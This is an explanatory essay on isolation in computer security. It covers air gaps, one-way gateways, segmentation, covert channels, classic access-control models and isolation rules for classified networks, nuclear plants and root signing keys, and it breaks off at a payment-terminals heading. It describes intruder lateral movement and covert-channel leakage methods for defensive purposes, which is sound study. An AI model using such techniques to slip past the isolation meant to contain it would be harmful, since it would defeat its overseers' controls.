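# Isolation as a security requirement: the reasons for it, the losses where it was missing, and what carries over to AI systems

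## What isolation means in security

In security, isolation is any arrangement that removes or narrows the paths by which people, data or commands can reach a protected thing. Institutions that guard state secrets, reactor controls, bank reserves or jewels relied on it long before they had computers, and the first computer security specialists adopted it. Ware (1970), in *Security Controls for Computer Systems*, a study for the US Defense Department, described the field's traditional principle as isolating the whole machine in a place that outsiders could hardly penetrate. This was already becoming harder to do because users had begun to share one machine from distant terminals. Companies that build AI systems now face a similar problem because their staff and products use their most valuable files all day.

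Bangladesh Bank sends its payment orders over Swift, the messaging network through which banks instruct one another to move money. The room for this work held four servers and four monitors, according to The Daily Star's *Bangladesh Bank exposed to hackers by cheap switches, no firewall*. After thieves took $81 million in February 2016, police alleged that the Swift computers shared a network with about 5,000 other bank computers, all reachable from the open internet. The police gave no evidence and Swift declined to comment, according to Fortune's *Bangladesh Police Blame SWIFT for Mistakes That Allowed $81 Million Bank Heist* (2016). If the allegation is right, the lock on the room's door protected little, because an intruder on any of those office machines had a network path to the payment terminals. Police said the room should have had its own local network, with no link to the rest of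 the bank or to the internet. Swift's mandatory controls now include protecting critical systems from the general IT environment, and the Secure Controls Framework, a catalogue that maps security standards onto one another, gives the wording as "a separated secure zone".

Engineers call the first layout a flat network: it has no internal divisions, so one compromised machine can reach most others.

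### Grades of separation

Several arrangements lie between a flat network and a computer with no connections at all. They differ mainly in what can still cross.

The strongest form of isolation is the air gap, in which a computer or network has no network connection to any less trusted one. Waterfall Security's *Cross-Domain Solutions* (2025) rules out Ethernet cable, Wi-Fi and optical fibre. People still carry data across on USB sticks and laptops or inside newly bought equipment. Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) points out that anyone who passes removable media between two systems has in effect bridged the gap, and routine maintenance and patching regularly give people reason to do so. A determined attacker may also find a covert channel, a path that carries information though nobody designed it to.

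Waterfall Security, which sells one-way gateways and so has an interest in the distinction, warns that people now also use "air gap" for networks with an indirect internet connection. Even the standard glossary definition requires only that systems have no physical connection and that people move data between them by hand. In 2022 members of the CA/Browser Forum, which sets rules for the companies that issue website certificates, discussed adding the words "or wirelessly" in an exchange that includes Josefowitz (2022), *Definition of "Air Gapped"*. Describing a system as air-gapped therefore does not specify which links an organisation has removed.

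A one-way gateway, also called a data diode, is hardware that lets data pass in only one direction. In a common design, the sending side has a light source, the receiving side has a light sensor, and there is no fibre for the return. Unlike with a software rule, a configuration mistake cannot restore two-way traffic, as *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)* points out. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued this guidance in 2026 with seven partner agencies; operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment. The guidance also stresses that the device controls the direction of the data but not its content, so malicious files sent in the permitted direction still get through.

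Inspected transfer allows data to cross in one or both directions after checks. Specialists call the equipment a cross-domain solution, the more trusted network the high side and the less trusted one the low side. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre, such a system blocks everything by default, ends the incoming connection at the boundary, checks or rebuilds the content, and passes on only data in a known good form. The NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) warns against picturing a single box between two networks, and Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* describes the approach as a pipeline of functions that builds confidence in the data step by step. Anything that fits the permitted form can still cross, including information hidden inside a legitimate document. The Australian agency acknowledges that, for complex file types,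 inspection can reduce how much these hidden channels can carry but is unlikely to close them.

Segmentation divides a network into zones and lets only chosen traffic pass between them. This is usually done with a firewall, which checks each connection against a list of rules. Any connection the rules allow gets through, whoever sends it. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Guidance for PCI DSS Scoping and Network Segmentation* (2016), written for businesses that handle payment cards, describes a common pattern in breaches: attackers take over a system that the company had judged irrelevant to card data, then move through neighbouring systems until they find a path to the data. The Council strongly recommends segmentation but says it is no "silver bullet". Segmentation can also be much finer. In the NCSC's example, a sensor may communicate only with its own controller, even inside its own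 zone. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2025) recommends this finer division, called microsegmentation, to federal agencies.

The weakest grade keeps everything on one machine and relies on access rules. The operating system labels each file and each user, and refuses a request when the labels do not match. Here the separation is only as good as the software and the labels, and somebody has to keep the labels correct for as long as the information exists. Virtual machines, which divide one physical computer into several simulated ones, have a similar weakness, since they share an underlying host that could connect one to another. (Zero trust, which the NCSC's *Zero trust architecture design principles* defines as treating the network as hostile and verifying every request, applies access rules throughout an organisation.)

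The grades are ordered by how many paths remain, which only roughly matches how safe they are. A one-way gateway that feeds documents into a secret network has fewer paths than an inspected transfer, but it will deliver an infected document that an inspection might have caught. Two one-way gateways side by side, with ordinary software on the trusted side processing what arrives, amount to a two-way connection. The NCSC considers that design a mistake to avoid.

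### How an intruder reaches the valuable system

The first machine an intruder compromises is seldom the one they want. Moving from it to other machines inside the same organisation is called lateral movement, and the NSA's *Advancing Zero Trust Maturity Throughout the Network and Environment Pillar* (2024) describes it as one of the most common techniques attackers use once inside.

An attack typically starts when an employee opens a convincing message and runs the attacker's program. The intruder then controls one office computer, with that employee's permissions. From there the intruder maps the network to learn which servers exist and who administers them, and looks for passwords or login tokens left behind by users with broader permissions. The intruder uses these to log in to a second machine, then a third. The server that checks everybody's logins is a favourite target, because whoever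 controls it can pose as almost anyone. The intruder then moves to the computer of someone who works with the valuable system every day, and logs in to the system from there. To steal data, the intruder also needs a way to send it out of the network.

Isolation matters even when everyone on the network is authorized to be there. In the NCSC's example of a flat industrial network, a contractor who connects remotely to service one device can reach all the others.

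The grades of separation interrupt the sequence at different points.

| Separation around the valuable system | Where the intrusion halts | What the intruder needs next |
|---|---|---|
| Air gap | After the office network; stolen logins have nowhere further to go | A person or device that physically crosses, and another crossing to bring data out |
| One-way gateway, outward only | After the office network; readings come out but no command goes in | Another way in, such as a technician's laptop |
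| One-way gateway, inward only | After a malicious file has arrived; nothing can return by that route | A separate way out |
| Inspected transfer | At the boundary, if the file or message fails the checks | Harmful content in a permitted form, or a flaw in the checking software |
| Segmentation by firewall | Partway, when a machine tries a connection that is not on the list | Control of a machine whose connections are on the list |
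| Access rules on a shared machine | At the final request, if the account lacks permission | An account with permission, or a flaw in the shared software |

In a three-month exercise in 2022, CISA staff played the attacker at the request of a large operator of critical infrastructure (CISA, 2023). The operator had divided its network by both logical and geographical boundaries. The team sent tailored emails, gained control of workstations at separate sites, moved from one of them to a badly configured server, and from there took over the server that manages logins. With forged credentials, it crossed between sites and reached workstations directly connected to the sensitive business systems it was after. A login check that required a second proof of identity kept it out of one system, and it had a plausible plan for reaching the other when time ran out. The operator, whose security CISA rated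 as mature, noticed nothing, even when the team tried to set off a response. One exercise cannot establish how often segmentation fails, but in this one the internal boundaries did not stop the team from getting within one machine of its targets.

An organisation can isolate the source of danger instead of the asset it wants to protect. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing network segmentation and segregation* (2012) describes an organisation whose sensitive data was stored almost everywhere, so isolating the data would have cost too much. Staff instead read email and browsed the web on a remote desktop in a separate zone, where a malicious attachment could reach little if it ran.

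### People and objects

Compartmentalisation limits each person or system to the information its task requires. Electronic Design's *Air-Gapped Networks (Part 1)* (2023) explains that US intelligence agencies do this with Sensitive Compartmented Information, which a reader can access only with both a security clearance and a need to know. The Australian Cyber Security Centre applies the same principle to machines, so a network should not let two computers communicate unless they need to. The two practices also share a weakness, because an employee who belongs to two compartments is a path between them, much like a laptop that is used on two networks.

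Compartments restrict what a person knows, while separation of duties limits what they can do alone. The NCSC applies separation of duties to systems as well as staff, so a program that monitors a plant should not be able to control it. On classified US networks, one official approves changes, other officers audit the network, and designated agents handle data transfers.

The paths to a physical object are doors, corridors and the people who handle it. A vault reduces them to one entrance that guards can watch. Distance leaves more paths open but makes each one longer, which gives people more time to respond to an alarm. A two-person rule prevents one bribed or careless employee from using the entrance alone. Secure rooms for US intelligence work combine such measures with computer isolation. Electronic Design describes steel frames, soundproofing, walls that block radio signals and a door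 like that of a bank vault. Visitors leave their phones in lockers outside. Staff shred retired disk drives into small particles before two witnesses with special clearances, because data could also leave on a discarded drive.

### Three aims

People who demand isolation may want different things from it. An intelligence agency wants to keep secrets in, so it worries most about data flowing from the high side to the low side. For a power station operator, who wants to keep commands and tampering out, the dangerous traffic flows in the other direction. The operator may not mind if a stranger learns a boiler's temperature, but minds very much if the stranger can change it.

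The Australian Cyber Security Centre also sorts threats by direction, and it adds a mixed case in which an attacker sends malicious software up to the high side so that it can pass data back down. Protecting secrets therefore requires watching the inward path as well. A one-way gateway shows how the two aims differ. If it points outward from a power station, engineers can read the instruments from anywhere, but nobody can use the connection to reach the controls. If it points outward from an archive of secrets, it gives the secrets a way out.

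An organisation that expects intruders or malware to get in somewhere has the separate aim of limiting how far the damage spreads. Strong isolation from the outside world does not achieve this. TSMC, the Taiwanese chip maker, kept its factories off the internet but connected them to one another. In 2018 an operator attached a new machine before anyone had scanned it for viruses, and the WannaCry worm spread from it through the factory network, at a cost that Electronic Design puts at $200 million. Dividing that network into separate parts would have helped contain the worm.

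Dividing a site this way also gives its operator more options in an emergency. According to the NCSC, the operator of a site without internal divisions can do little except cut every external connection. Internal controls let the operator cut off only the affected supplier or service, and one-way hardware can keep instrument readings flowing while everything else is disconnected.

### What isolation costs

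Updating software is the most regular burden of isolation. Software makers distribute fixes online, so the people who run an isolated machine must either leave known flaws in place or bring the fixes across the boundary and risk letting in something harmful with them. The problem is harder for highly classified facilities. Electronic Design reports that they cannot simply install commercial software, and that special teams at the software companies remove outside components and write replacements. A marketing executive at a data-storage company wrote the article, though this account does not depend on the company's products.

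Isolation also slows ordinary work. BAE Systems' *Cloud burst securing data cross domains* describes government staff who move data by hand and switch between several screens, desktops and phones, sometimes in different rooms or buildings. BAE sells a remedy for this and gives no figures for the time lost. Isolation may also end remote support, and then a supplier's engineer has to travel to the site.

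Intermediate grades of isolation save some of this labour but create other work. The Australian Cyber Security Centre estimates that an inspected transfer is likely to cost far more to operate than other systems of similar scale, partly because it requires specialists with security clearances. Firewall rules are cheaper, but somebody must revise them whenever the network or the business changes.

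The burdens of isolation affect security directly, because people look for ways around them. The Australian agency warns that users may try to carry data across an air gap in uncontrolled ways. An air gap that makes daily work too hard can therefore lead to more unchecked transfers than a weaker boundary with a quick, approved route through it.

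## The theoretical case for physical separation

Before the 1960s a computer usually ran one job at a time. Operators could keep classified data separate by running a classified job alone and removing its output before starting the next user's job. Time-sharing ended this separation by keeping several users' programs and data in the same memory and switching between the programs so quickly that each user seemed to have the machine to themselves.

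*Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) describes how the US military's concern sharpened in 1967. A large defence contractor had proposed selling commercial customers time on a mainframe it also used for a classified aircraft project, and the Defense Department realised it had no policy for such a case. In the same year, Bernard Peters of the NSA told a computing conference that designers must treat users' programs as hostile. Some memory protection then on sale stopped one program from overwriting another's data but not from reading it. Peters expected the remedy, a properly designed control program, to cost only about 10 per cent more than a minimal one.

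### Open and closed environments

The task force led by Willis Ware began work in October 1967 and distinguished two kinds of environment. In a closed environment, every user has a security clearance and works at a guarded terminal connected to the computer by protected lines. In an open environment, some users have no clearance, and their terminals and lines are unprotected. The task force concluded in 1970 that existing technology could make a shared computer acceptably secure in a closed environment but not in an open one. It advised against putting classified information on an open system unless the owner could accept a significant risk of accidental disclosure.

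Defense Department rules then prohibited shared systems. The task force did not want a separate computer for every secret, and it asked for a change to the rules so that contractors and military centres could gain experience with shared systems. It still relied on a physical boundary, but the boundary could enclose the users, terminals and lines as well as the computer, so its protection depended on whether the people inside could be trusted.

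The US Air Force commissioned a second study because one of its officers, Major Roger Schell, thought the first had offered almost no solutions. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) reported for a panel of specialists concerned mainly with malicious users, who have legitimate access and write programs to defeat the controls. Guards and encrypted lines do not stop them. The usual precaution was to clear every user to the level of the most secret file on the machine. Anderson wrote that this eliminated the inside threat "by definition", but a spy who had passed the clearance process would still have had access.

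The panel's remedy was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program. It compares each attempt with a list of what the program's user may do. It has to meet three conditions: nobody can tamper with it, no program can bypass it, and it is small enough to analyse and test completely. The panel applied these conditions to a Honeywell computer. A hardware check confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but when the program needed to read or write a file, the operating system did this for it, mostly with the check suspended. The whole operating system therefore counted as part of the security mechanism. It had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to test completely.

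Anderson called patching known faults "futile" as a way to secure a machine that holds several levels of secrets. After one large system failed a penetration exercise, its user and its manufacturer made more than 250 changes. The repairs and testing took 10 to 15 person-years over six months. In a second exercise, testers broke in again with less than one person-week of effort. The panel knew of no exercise in which testers had failed to break in, and it pointed out that even a failed attack would prove little, because the testers might have overlooked something.

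The core theoretical argument for separation is that a defender who relies on software has to find every flaw, while an attacker needs only one. A defender who removes the attacker's path to the machine has fewer flaws to find, since an attacker cannot exploit flaws in a machine they cannot reach. The panel instead recommended building better shared machines from scratch.

### How programs leak through what they share

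A reference monitor controls which files a program may open. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) showed why this is not enough. Suppose a customer runs somebody else's tax program on confidential accounts. The customer can keep the program away from all other files, but it must read the accounts to do its work. The confinement problem is how to prevent the program from passing the accounts to its owner. Such a leak is harder to notice than a miscalculation, which produces wrong answers, because it generally leaves no sign.

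Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious. The program could store the data until its owner next calls it, write the data to a file that the owner can read, or send the owner a message. It could also encode information in the bill for its services. Restricting the form of the bill cuts this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it is much harder.

Another leak uses file locks. Many systems prevent one program from writing to a file while another is reading it. The leaking program can hold a file open for reading to signal a one or leave it closed to signal a zero, and a cooperating program detects the signal by trying to open the same file for writing and seeing whether it is blocked. Two more files keep the programs in step, so they can repeat this to transmit a stream of data, even though file locks were not designed for communication.

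The last leak on the list needs no files. The program varies how much it calculates and how much it uses the disk, and the accomplice watches the machine's performance change. Other users' activity adds noise, but a suitable code can still transmit the information reliably, though perhaps very slowly, as long as the program has any effect on performance. Lampson introduced the term "covert channel" for paths of this kind, and later specialists extended it to file locks.

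Total isolation, in which a confined program keeps no memory between runs and calls no other program, would prevent leaks. Lampson considered it quite impractical because programs depend on the operating system for almost everything and make some calls to it automatically. The alternative was to trust the operating system and confine every other program that the confined program called. The customer would specify in advance what an outsider could observe, such as the bill or the running time, and the operating system would slow the program down or add unnecessary disk activity to meet that specification. Because this could use a lot of computing resources, Lampson suggested that some customers might accept a limit on the rate of leakage instead.

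Lampson believed that a trustworthy operating system was possible but doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. MacKenzie and Pottinger report a theoretical analysis from 1976 that found no algorithm could certify the safety of every possible protection system, though particular systems might still be proved safe. In practice, developers in the 1970s could not close every channel, and closing many of them slowed the machine for legitimate users. A team that built a secure version of the software for IBM's System/370 computers settled for reducing the channels to "acceptable bandwidths".

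Putting the two programs on separate computers removes most of these channels at once, because the programs no longer share a processor, a disk or file locks. Two machines in the same room may still affect each other through heat or sound, at rates that experimenters have measured.

### Rules for controlled sharing

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder define complete isolation as a division into compartments between which neither information nor control can flow. They observe that a user of such a system might just as well have a private computer. Most users want to share something, so Saltzer and Schroeder propose eight principles for designing systems that allow sharing.

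The principle of least privilege requires every program and user to have only the permissions needed for the job. This limits the damage from an accident and leaves fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a permission. Saltzer and Schroeder cite the military's need-to-know rule as an example.

Least common mechanism means that users should share as little machinery as possible. Every shared part is a potential path between users and has to satisfy every user. This principle comes closest of the eight to a general argument for separate machines.

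Separation of privilege requires two keys, held by different people or programs, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to defeat the protection. Banks use it for safe-deposit boxes and military commanders for nuclear weapons.

An air gap takes least common mechanism about as far as it can go, but it does not provide the other two principles. If every employee on an isolated network has full permissions, one dishonest employee can still do anything on it.

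Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, supplied a mathematical description of secrecy on a shared computer. Two rules form its core:

- **No reading up.** A user with a secret clearance can read secret and unclassified files but not top-secret ones.
- **No writing down.** A program that is reading a secret file cannot write to an unclassified one. More generally, if a program can read file A and alter file B, then B's classification must be at least as high as A's.

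The first rule copies the practice for paper documents. The second became necessary because programs act on behalf of users. A Trojan horse, a program that performs a useful task while secretly doing something else, could use a cleared user's permissions to copy secret text into an unclassified file. Checking every program for hidden behaviour would be daunting, but the second rule blocks the copy whether or not the program is malicious.

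Bell and LaPadula also proved that a system remains secure if it starts in a secure state and obeys the rules at every change. In 1985 John McLean of the US Naval Research Laboratory described a system that answered any request by lowering every user and file to the lowest classification. McLean argued that this made the system plainly insecure, even though it satisfied the theorem. Researchers disagree about whether his example refutes the model.

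The two rules protect only secrecy. They permit a program with no clearance to write to a top-secret file, because doing so discloses nothing. In a power station, an attacker could cause damage with such a write. A computer that enforces the rules therefore has the same weakness as a one-way gateway into a secret network.

Strict enforcement also disrupts ordinary services. A program that manages printing for the whole system must read top-secret documents and also send unclassified ones to the printer, so it breaks the rule against writing to a lower classification level. Designers have to exempt it and then verify separately that it never mixes the two kinds of documents. Backup software and network connections have the same problem.

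In *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (1981), Rushby proposed that designers first imagine each component running on its own computer, and assign the security decisions to a few trusted components that handle communication between the others. A small program, the separation kernel, then runs all the components on one processor. Its only task is to make that processor behave like the separate machines. Because the kernel does not decide who may see what, engineers can verify it without considering what the trusted components do, using a method Rushby called "proof of separability".

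Rushby argues that a shared machine has to isolate its programs as well as physically separate computers would. If the proof that it does so is sound and the hardware behaves as the proof assumes, the owner gets the isolation of several computers while buying only one. If either condition fails, one flaw may expose everything on the machine.

### The price of a trusted shared machine

Separation was already expensive in 1972. The Air Force bought extra computers, ran classified jobs at night with a cleaning procedure between classification levels, and gave security clearances to people who never handled secrets. Anderson estimated that these practices added between 10 per cent and more than 100 per cent to the cost of a system, averaging about 40 per cent. On annual spending of roughly $347 million, this came to about $100 million. Staff also had less complete and less timely information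 because they could not easily combine data from different levels. The panel was asking for money to develop an alternative, so it had reason to emphasise these costs, but it called its average conservative.

The alternative, proving that a system's software was secure, also took a great deal of work. According to MacKenzie and Pottinger, researchers at SRI International in California began designing a Provably Secure Operating System in 1973. By 1980 the specification filled 400 pages, the proofs were incomplete, and the researchers suggested that the "P" might stand for "potentially". On another project, trained specialists verified between two and six lines of code per working day, and the whole profession probably had fewer than 200 such people. When the Defense Department issued its criteria for trusted systems in 1985, even the highest grade, A1, required a proof of the design but not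 of the code.

Few customers bought the resulting systems. Honeywell's SCOMP, the first system to earn an A1 rating, sold fewer than 30 copies. Digital Equipment Corporation conceived a secure kernel for its VAX computers in 1981 and began full trials with outside users in late 1989. By then the intended hardware was slow and expensive compared with newer models, and many customers had moved from shared machines to individual workstations. The company cancelled the product because it did not expect to recover its costs, partly because of US export controls. Official evaluation could take years, so trusted systems reached the market late and at high prices. Buyers often waived their own security requirements and chose something cheaper and newer, which kept the market small.

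These difficulties help explain why separate networks persisted. An organisation could build one from ordinary equipment without waiting for a proof, and an inspector can check for a cable more easily than for a hidden flaw in 50,000 program statements, roughly the size of the VAX kernel. Some rated products also depended on isolation. In 1996, the security rating of Microsoft's Windows NT applied only to machines with no network connection and with their floppy drives disabled. However, the effort that proof required reflects the tools of the 1970s and 1980s, and easier verification would weaken this part of the case for separate hardware.

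### Five thousand machines or eight

A simple calculation shows how much separation could achieve. Suppose that each machine has a 0.1 per cent chance of compromise in a year, and that each machine's fate is independent of the others. The chance that all *n* machines survive is 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance that at least one falls is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. For 5,000 machines this is about 99.3 per cent. For eight machines it is about 0.8 per cent. (The sizes follow the layout that police alleged at Bangladesh Bank.)

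The comparison matters to the owner of eight valuable machines only if an intruder who compromises any of the 5,000 can then reach the eight. This may be easy on a flat network, but it is not certain. If intruders succeeded one time in ten, the risk to the eight would be about 10 per cent, still more than ten times the risk on a separate network.

It is unrealistic to assume that machines are compromised independently, because they run the same software and administrators reuse passwords. Suppose instead that in one year out of ten attackers have a new technique that raises each machine's chance of compromise to 0.9 per cent, and that in the other nine years the chance is about 0.011 per cent. The average is still 0.1 per cent. The chance that at least one of the 5,000 is compromised in a given year drops to about 48 per cent, while the figure for the eight hardly changes. In the extreme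 case, where all machines are compromised together or not at all, both groups have the same 0.1 per cent risk. Clustering therefore narrows the difference in risk between the two groups, though it also means that many machines are compromised in a bad year. It can also defeat separation, for instance if both networks install the same infected update.

The isolated machines may also differ from the rest in how much risk they face. Nobody reads email on them, which should lower their risk, but they may receive security fixes late. If late fixes tripled each machine's yearly risk to 0.3 per cent, the combined risk for the eight would rise to about 2.4 per cent.

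A bridge between the networks can do far more damage than this. Suppose a technician connected the eight machines to the office network for a repair and forgot to remove the cable. Under the original assumptions, if *b* is the chance that an intruder on the larger network finds and crosses the connection within the year, the risk to the eight machines is about 1 − 0.992 × (1 − 0.993*b*).

| Chance that an intruder finds and crosses the bridge | Yearly chance that at least one of the eight falls |
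|---|---|
| No bridge | 0.8 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 1.8 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 11 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 100 per cent | 99.3 per cent |

Since an intruder is almost certain to be among the 5,000, the risk to the eight depends almost entirely on the bridge. If intruders cross it more than half the time, most of the gain from separation is lost. Even if they cross it only one time in a hundred, the remaining risk more than doubles. The 1972 panel had a similar concern about networks. Anderson warned that computers appear to interact safely, which masks the danger of linking them, and that a malicious user who controls one computer may compromise the whole network.

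Theory cannot determine the value of *b*, which depends on how often staff make temporary connections, whether anyone searches for forgotten ones, and how quickly staff remove them. The 0.1 per cent and the tripling for late fixes are also assumptions. An organisation also has to weigh any reduction in risk against delayed work, duplicate equipment and the shortcuts that frustrated employees may take. Only the records of real networks, including those that failed, can show how well people maintain these boundaries and how large these drawbacks are.

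## Where isolation is required today, and the zero-trust alternative

Institutions write security rules after years of guarding something valuable, and sometimes after losing it. The rules are indirect evidence, because a committee can write a mistaken one, but they show which boundaries experienced people considered worth the expense. The five most relevant sets of rules cover classified US networks, nuclear plants, industrial control systems, the keys that internet security depends on, and bank payment terminals.

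### Classified networks and shielded rooms

US agencies run separate networks for different levels of secrecy. The Defense Department's SIPRNet carries information classified up to Secret, and JWICS carries Top Secret and compartmented intelligence. Data moves between these networks and less trusted ones through inspected transfers or by hand.

The current policy is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), which replaced policies from 1990 and 2022 and cites persistent threats from sophisticated adversaries. It puts the director of the NSA in charge of requirements for cross-domain solutions and lets the director issue emergency directives. The NSA tests products before agencies may treat them as approved. It may also direct how agencies separate levels of secrecy, "whether between systems or on the same system", so the policy does not require separate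 computers for each level and leaves room for the trusted shared machine that the Air Force's panel wanted in 1972. Agency heads are responsible for compliance and must list their systems every year. One specialist told GovCIO Media that the policy's success will depend on how the administration responds when agencies miss its deadlines.

A separate rule, Intelligence Community Directive 705, governs the rooms. The directive, *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), was issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. It lets staff process, store, use or discuss compartmented intelligence only in a room that an official has accredited. It set uniform requirements so that agencies could use one another's rooms. An agency head may waive these requirements for a documented need but must report the waiver within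 30 days, and may not delegate the waiver power to the official who accredits the rooms. The directive leaves construction to supporting standards and doesn't mention radio shielding or computer networks.

Agencies could at first keep older secure rooms under older rules until the next accreditation. In January 2025 the Director of National Intelligence ordered every such room in the country to meet the new rules by the end of 2028 (Fisher, 2026, *Modernizing the Secure Area*). The stated reason was that China, Russia and others had become much better at intercepting electronic communications and stealing from sensitive sites. The 2025 changes require builders to put radio shielding into the walls, ceilings and doors, and to add measures against stray electromagnetic signals, sound and vibration (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025, *Leasing SCIF Space*). The government is paying for these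 measures to close covert channels that an air gap leaves open.

Fisher, who manages facility security at Honeywell Aerospace, estimates that a compliant room costs several times as much as ordinary office space. Stolley and colleagues, lawyers who advise landlords and contractors, expect that many existing rooms will need a complete rebuild and that accreditation will take 12 to 18 months. A contractor who does not comply may lose accreditation and, with it, government contracts. Neither account cites a particular loss from an unshielded room.

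### Nuclear plants

The federal rule for computers at US nuclear plants is 10 CFR 73.54, from 2009. The rule, listed in eCFR as *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*, requires "high assurance" of protection against cyber attacks for systems that serve safety, security and emergency preparedness. It also covers supporting equipment whose compromise would harm those functions. Operators must have layers of defence and be able to detect, respond to and recover from attacks. The rule does not mention an air gap.

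The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) current guidance, Regulatory Guide 5.71, *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2023), describes a five-level architecture, as Open Security Architecture's *10 CFR 73.54 Protection of Digital Computer and Communication Systems and Networks* notes. Sandia National Laboratories' *Design of Defensive Cybersecurity Architectures for Sodium Fast Reactors* (2026) explains that designers place each system in a zone according to the importance of what it does. Safety and security systems occupy the innermost level, and data flows only outward from the two most protected levels.

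Only one of the 55 operating plants wrote its security plan from this guide, and the other 54 used a template from the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (2026). The guide and the template each list 147 controls. The plants isolate their critical systems from the internet.

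The timeline of the rule by Sandia National Laboratories (2026) starts with an NRC security order of February 2002, five months after the September 11 attacks. It lists no computer intrusion at a plant among the rule's origins. The industry later petitioned to narrow the range of systems that operators must protect, and the NRC (2021) denied the petition.

Two inspectors enforce the rule on site, spending about a week at a plant after months of requesting documents. Since 2022 inspectors have completed two rounds and found hundreds of deficiencies. The Inspector General judged the inspection programme fundamentally robust, although eight of its 24 qualified inspectors had less than a year's experience. From 2026 the NRC sends one fewer contractor with each team and inspects each plant every three years instead of every two, which reduces inspections from 27 to 19 a year.

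The NRC may also relax some of the requirements. *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposes cutting about 19 per cent of the controls in the NRC's guide and changing how licensees handle safeguards information, which is sensitive but unclassified material about how a plant protects itself. Licensees must currently keep this information on standalone computers. Under the proposal, they could store it on a protected system and let staff view it from networked computers that don't keep copies. The NRC argues that standalone computers are a significant burden, especially for companies designing new reactors, and that cybersecurity has matured since it wrote the restriction.

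The NRC, an experienced regulator, is willing to give up isolation for one class of information, which is evidence against treating the practice as permanent. But the NRC was under a presidential order to reduce unnecessary burdens, so its proposal reflects political direction as well as technical judgement. In *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), the Union of Concerned Scientists objects that the wider package would save plant owners money by weakening defences against terrorists.

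### Industrial control systems

Factories, pipelines and water works mostly follow IEC 62443, an international series of standards. Work on it began in 2002, when companies were connecting plant equipment to office networks, and no single loss prompted it. Engineers first group equipment with similar security needs into zones. Every channel between zones belongs to a conduit, which the engineers must identify and protect. A water company might put its chemical dosing controllers in one zone and its billing computers in another, and allow a single conduit between them to carry consumption figures.

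The owner then assesses the risk to each zone and gives it a target from security level 1, for accidental or casual misuse, to level 4, for attackers with extensive resources and specialist skills. (RAND, a US research organisation, has a different scale for AI developers, and its top level, SL5, now has a draft standard.) The separation becomes stricter with each level:

- At level 1, logical segmentation is enough, for instance by a firewall's rules.
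- Level 2 adds physical segmentation, so control traffic has its own network equipment.
- A level 3 control network must be able to run without services from any other network.
- Only level 4 requires the ability to isolate critical control networks both logically and physically.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives similar advice in SP 800-82, its guide to operational technology, last revised in 2023. It recommends an intermediate zone between the office and plant networks. Office staff read copies of plant data from a server in that zone, so no connection runs directly between the two networks. The guide also discusses one-way gateways for owners who want a stronger boundary. Neither document binds a private company unless a regulator, customer or insurer adopts it, so enforcement varies greatly.

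### Offline root keys

A browser accepts a website as genuine because a certificate authority has vouched for it with a signing key. Each authority has a root key, which signs a small number of intermediate keys. The intermediate keys stay on connected machines and sign website certificates all day. If a thief copies an intermediate key, the authority can revoke it and issue another. A stolen root key is much worse, because browser makers have to remove the root from every browser.

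The CA/Browser Forum's network security rules require certificate authorities to keep root systems in a high-security zone, either offline or air-gapped from all other networks. Its baseline rules require a person to directly command each signature made with a root key. The Forum adopted the network rules in 2012, the year after intruders obtained fraudulent certificates from the Dutch authority DigiNotar. Outside auditors check each authority every year, and browser makers can stop trusting one that fails, which usually puts it out of business.

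The most public example of an offline key belongs to the domain name system, which translates website names into network addresses. Digital signatures let computers check that the answers are genuine, and the chain of signatures begins with one root key. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, keeps copies at two guarded sites, in California and Virginia. Four times a year it holds a ceremony to use the key:

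1. Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone, creates the working keys for a coming quarter. It keeps the secret halves and sends ICANN a file with the public halves for signature.
2. Staff and witnesses enter a guarded room that no employee can open alone. Cameras broadcast what follows, and an administrator reads from a published script.
3. One employee opens a safe containing the hardware security module, a device that stores the root key and erases it if someone tampers with the case. A second employee opens another safe, which holds locked deposit boxes.
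4. At least three of the site's seven outside volunteers unlock their own boxes and take out smart cards.
5. The administrator starts a laptop that has no hard disk or battery and connects it to the module. Neither has a link to any outside network. Three smart cards activate the module.
6. Verisign's file enters on a USB stick. The laptop displays a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file's contents, and Verisign's representative confirms that it matches the file the company sent.
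7. The module signs the working keys. The administrator copies the signatures to a USB stick, while the root key stays inside the module.
8. Staff seal the equipment in numbered tamper-evident bags and lock it away. ICANN sends the signatures to Verisign and publishes the records.

The air gap stops a remote intruder from using the key, but it would not stop a dishonest administrator, so the cards belong to people outside ICANN. Verisign's file still has to enter the room, and without the fingerprint, an attacker who replaced that file could obtain valid signatures without touching the key.

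The procedure can also fail by being too cautious. In February 2020 a faulty safe lock delayed a ceremony by several days. Two months later the pandemic kept volunteers from travelling, so ICANN signed nine months of working keys in one session, with some volunteers taking part remotely. Both problems were manageable because nobody needs the root key from day to day and the file that crosses the gap is small.

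### Payment terminals

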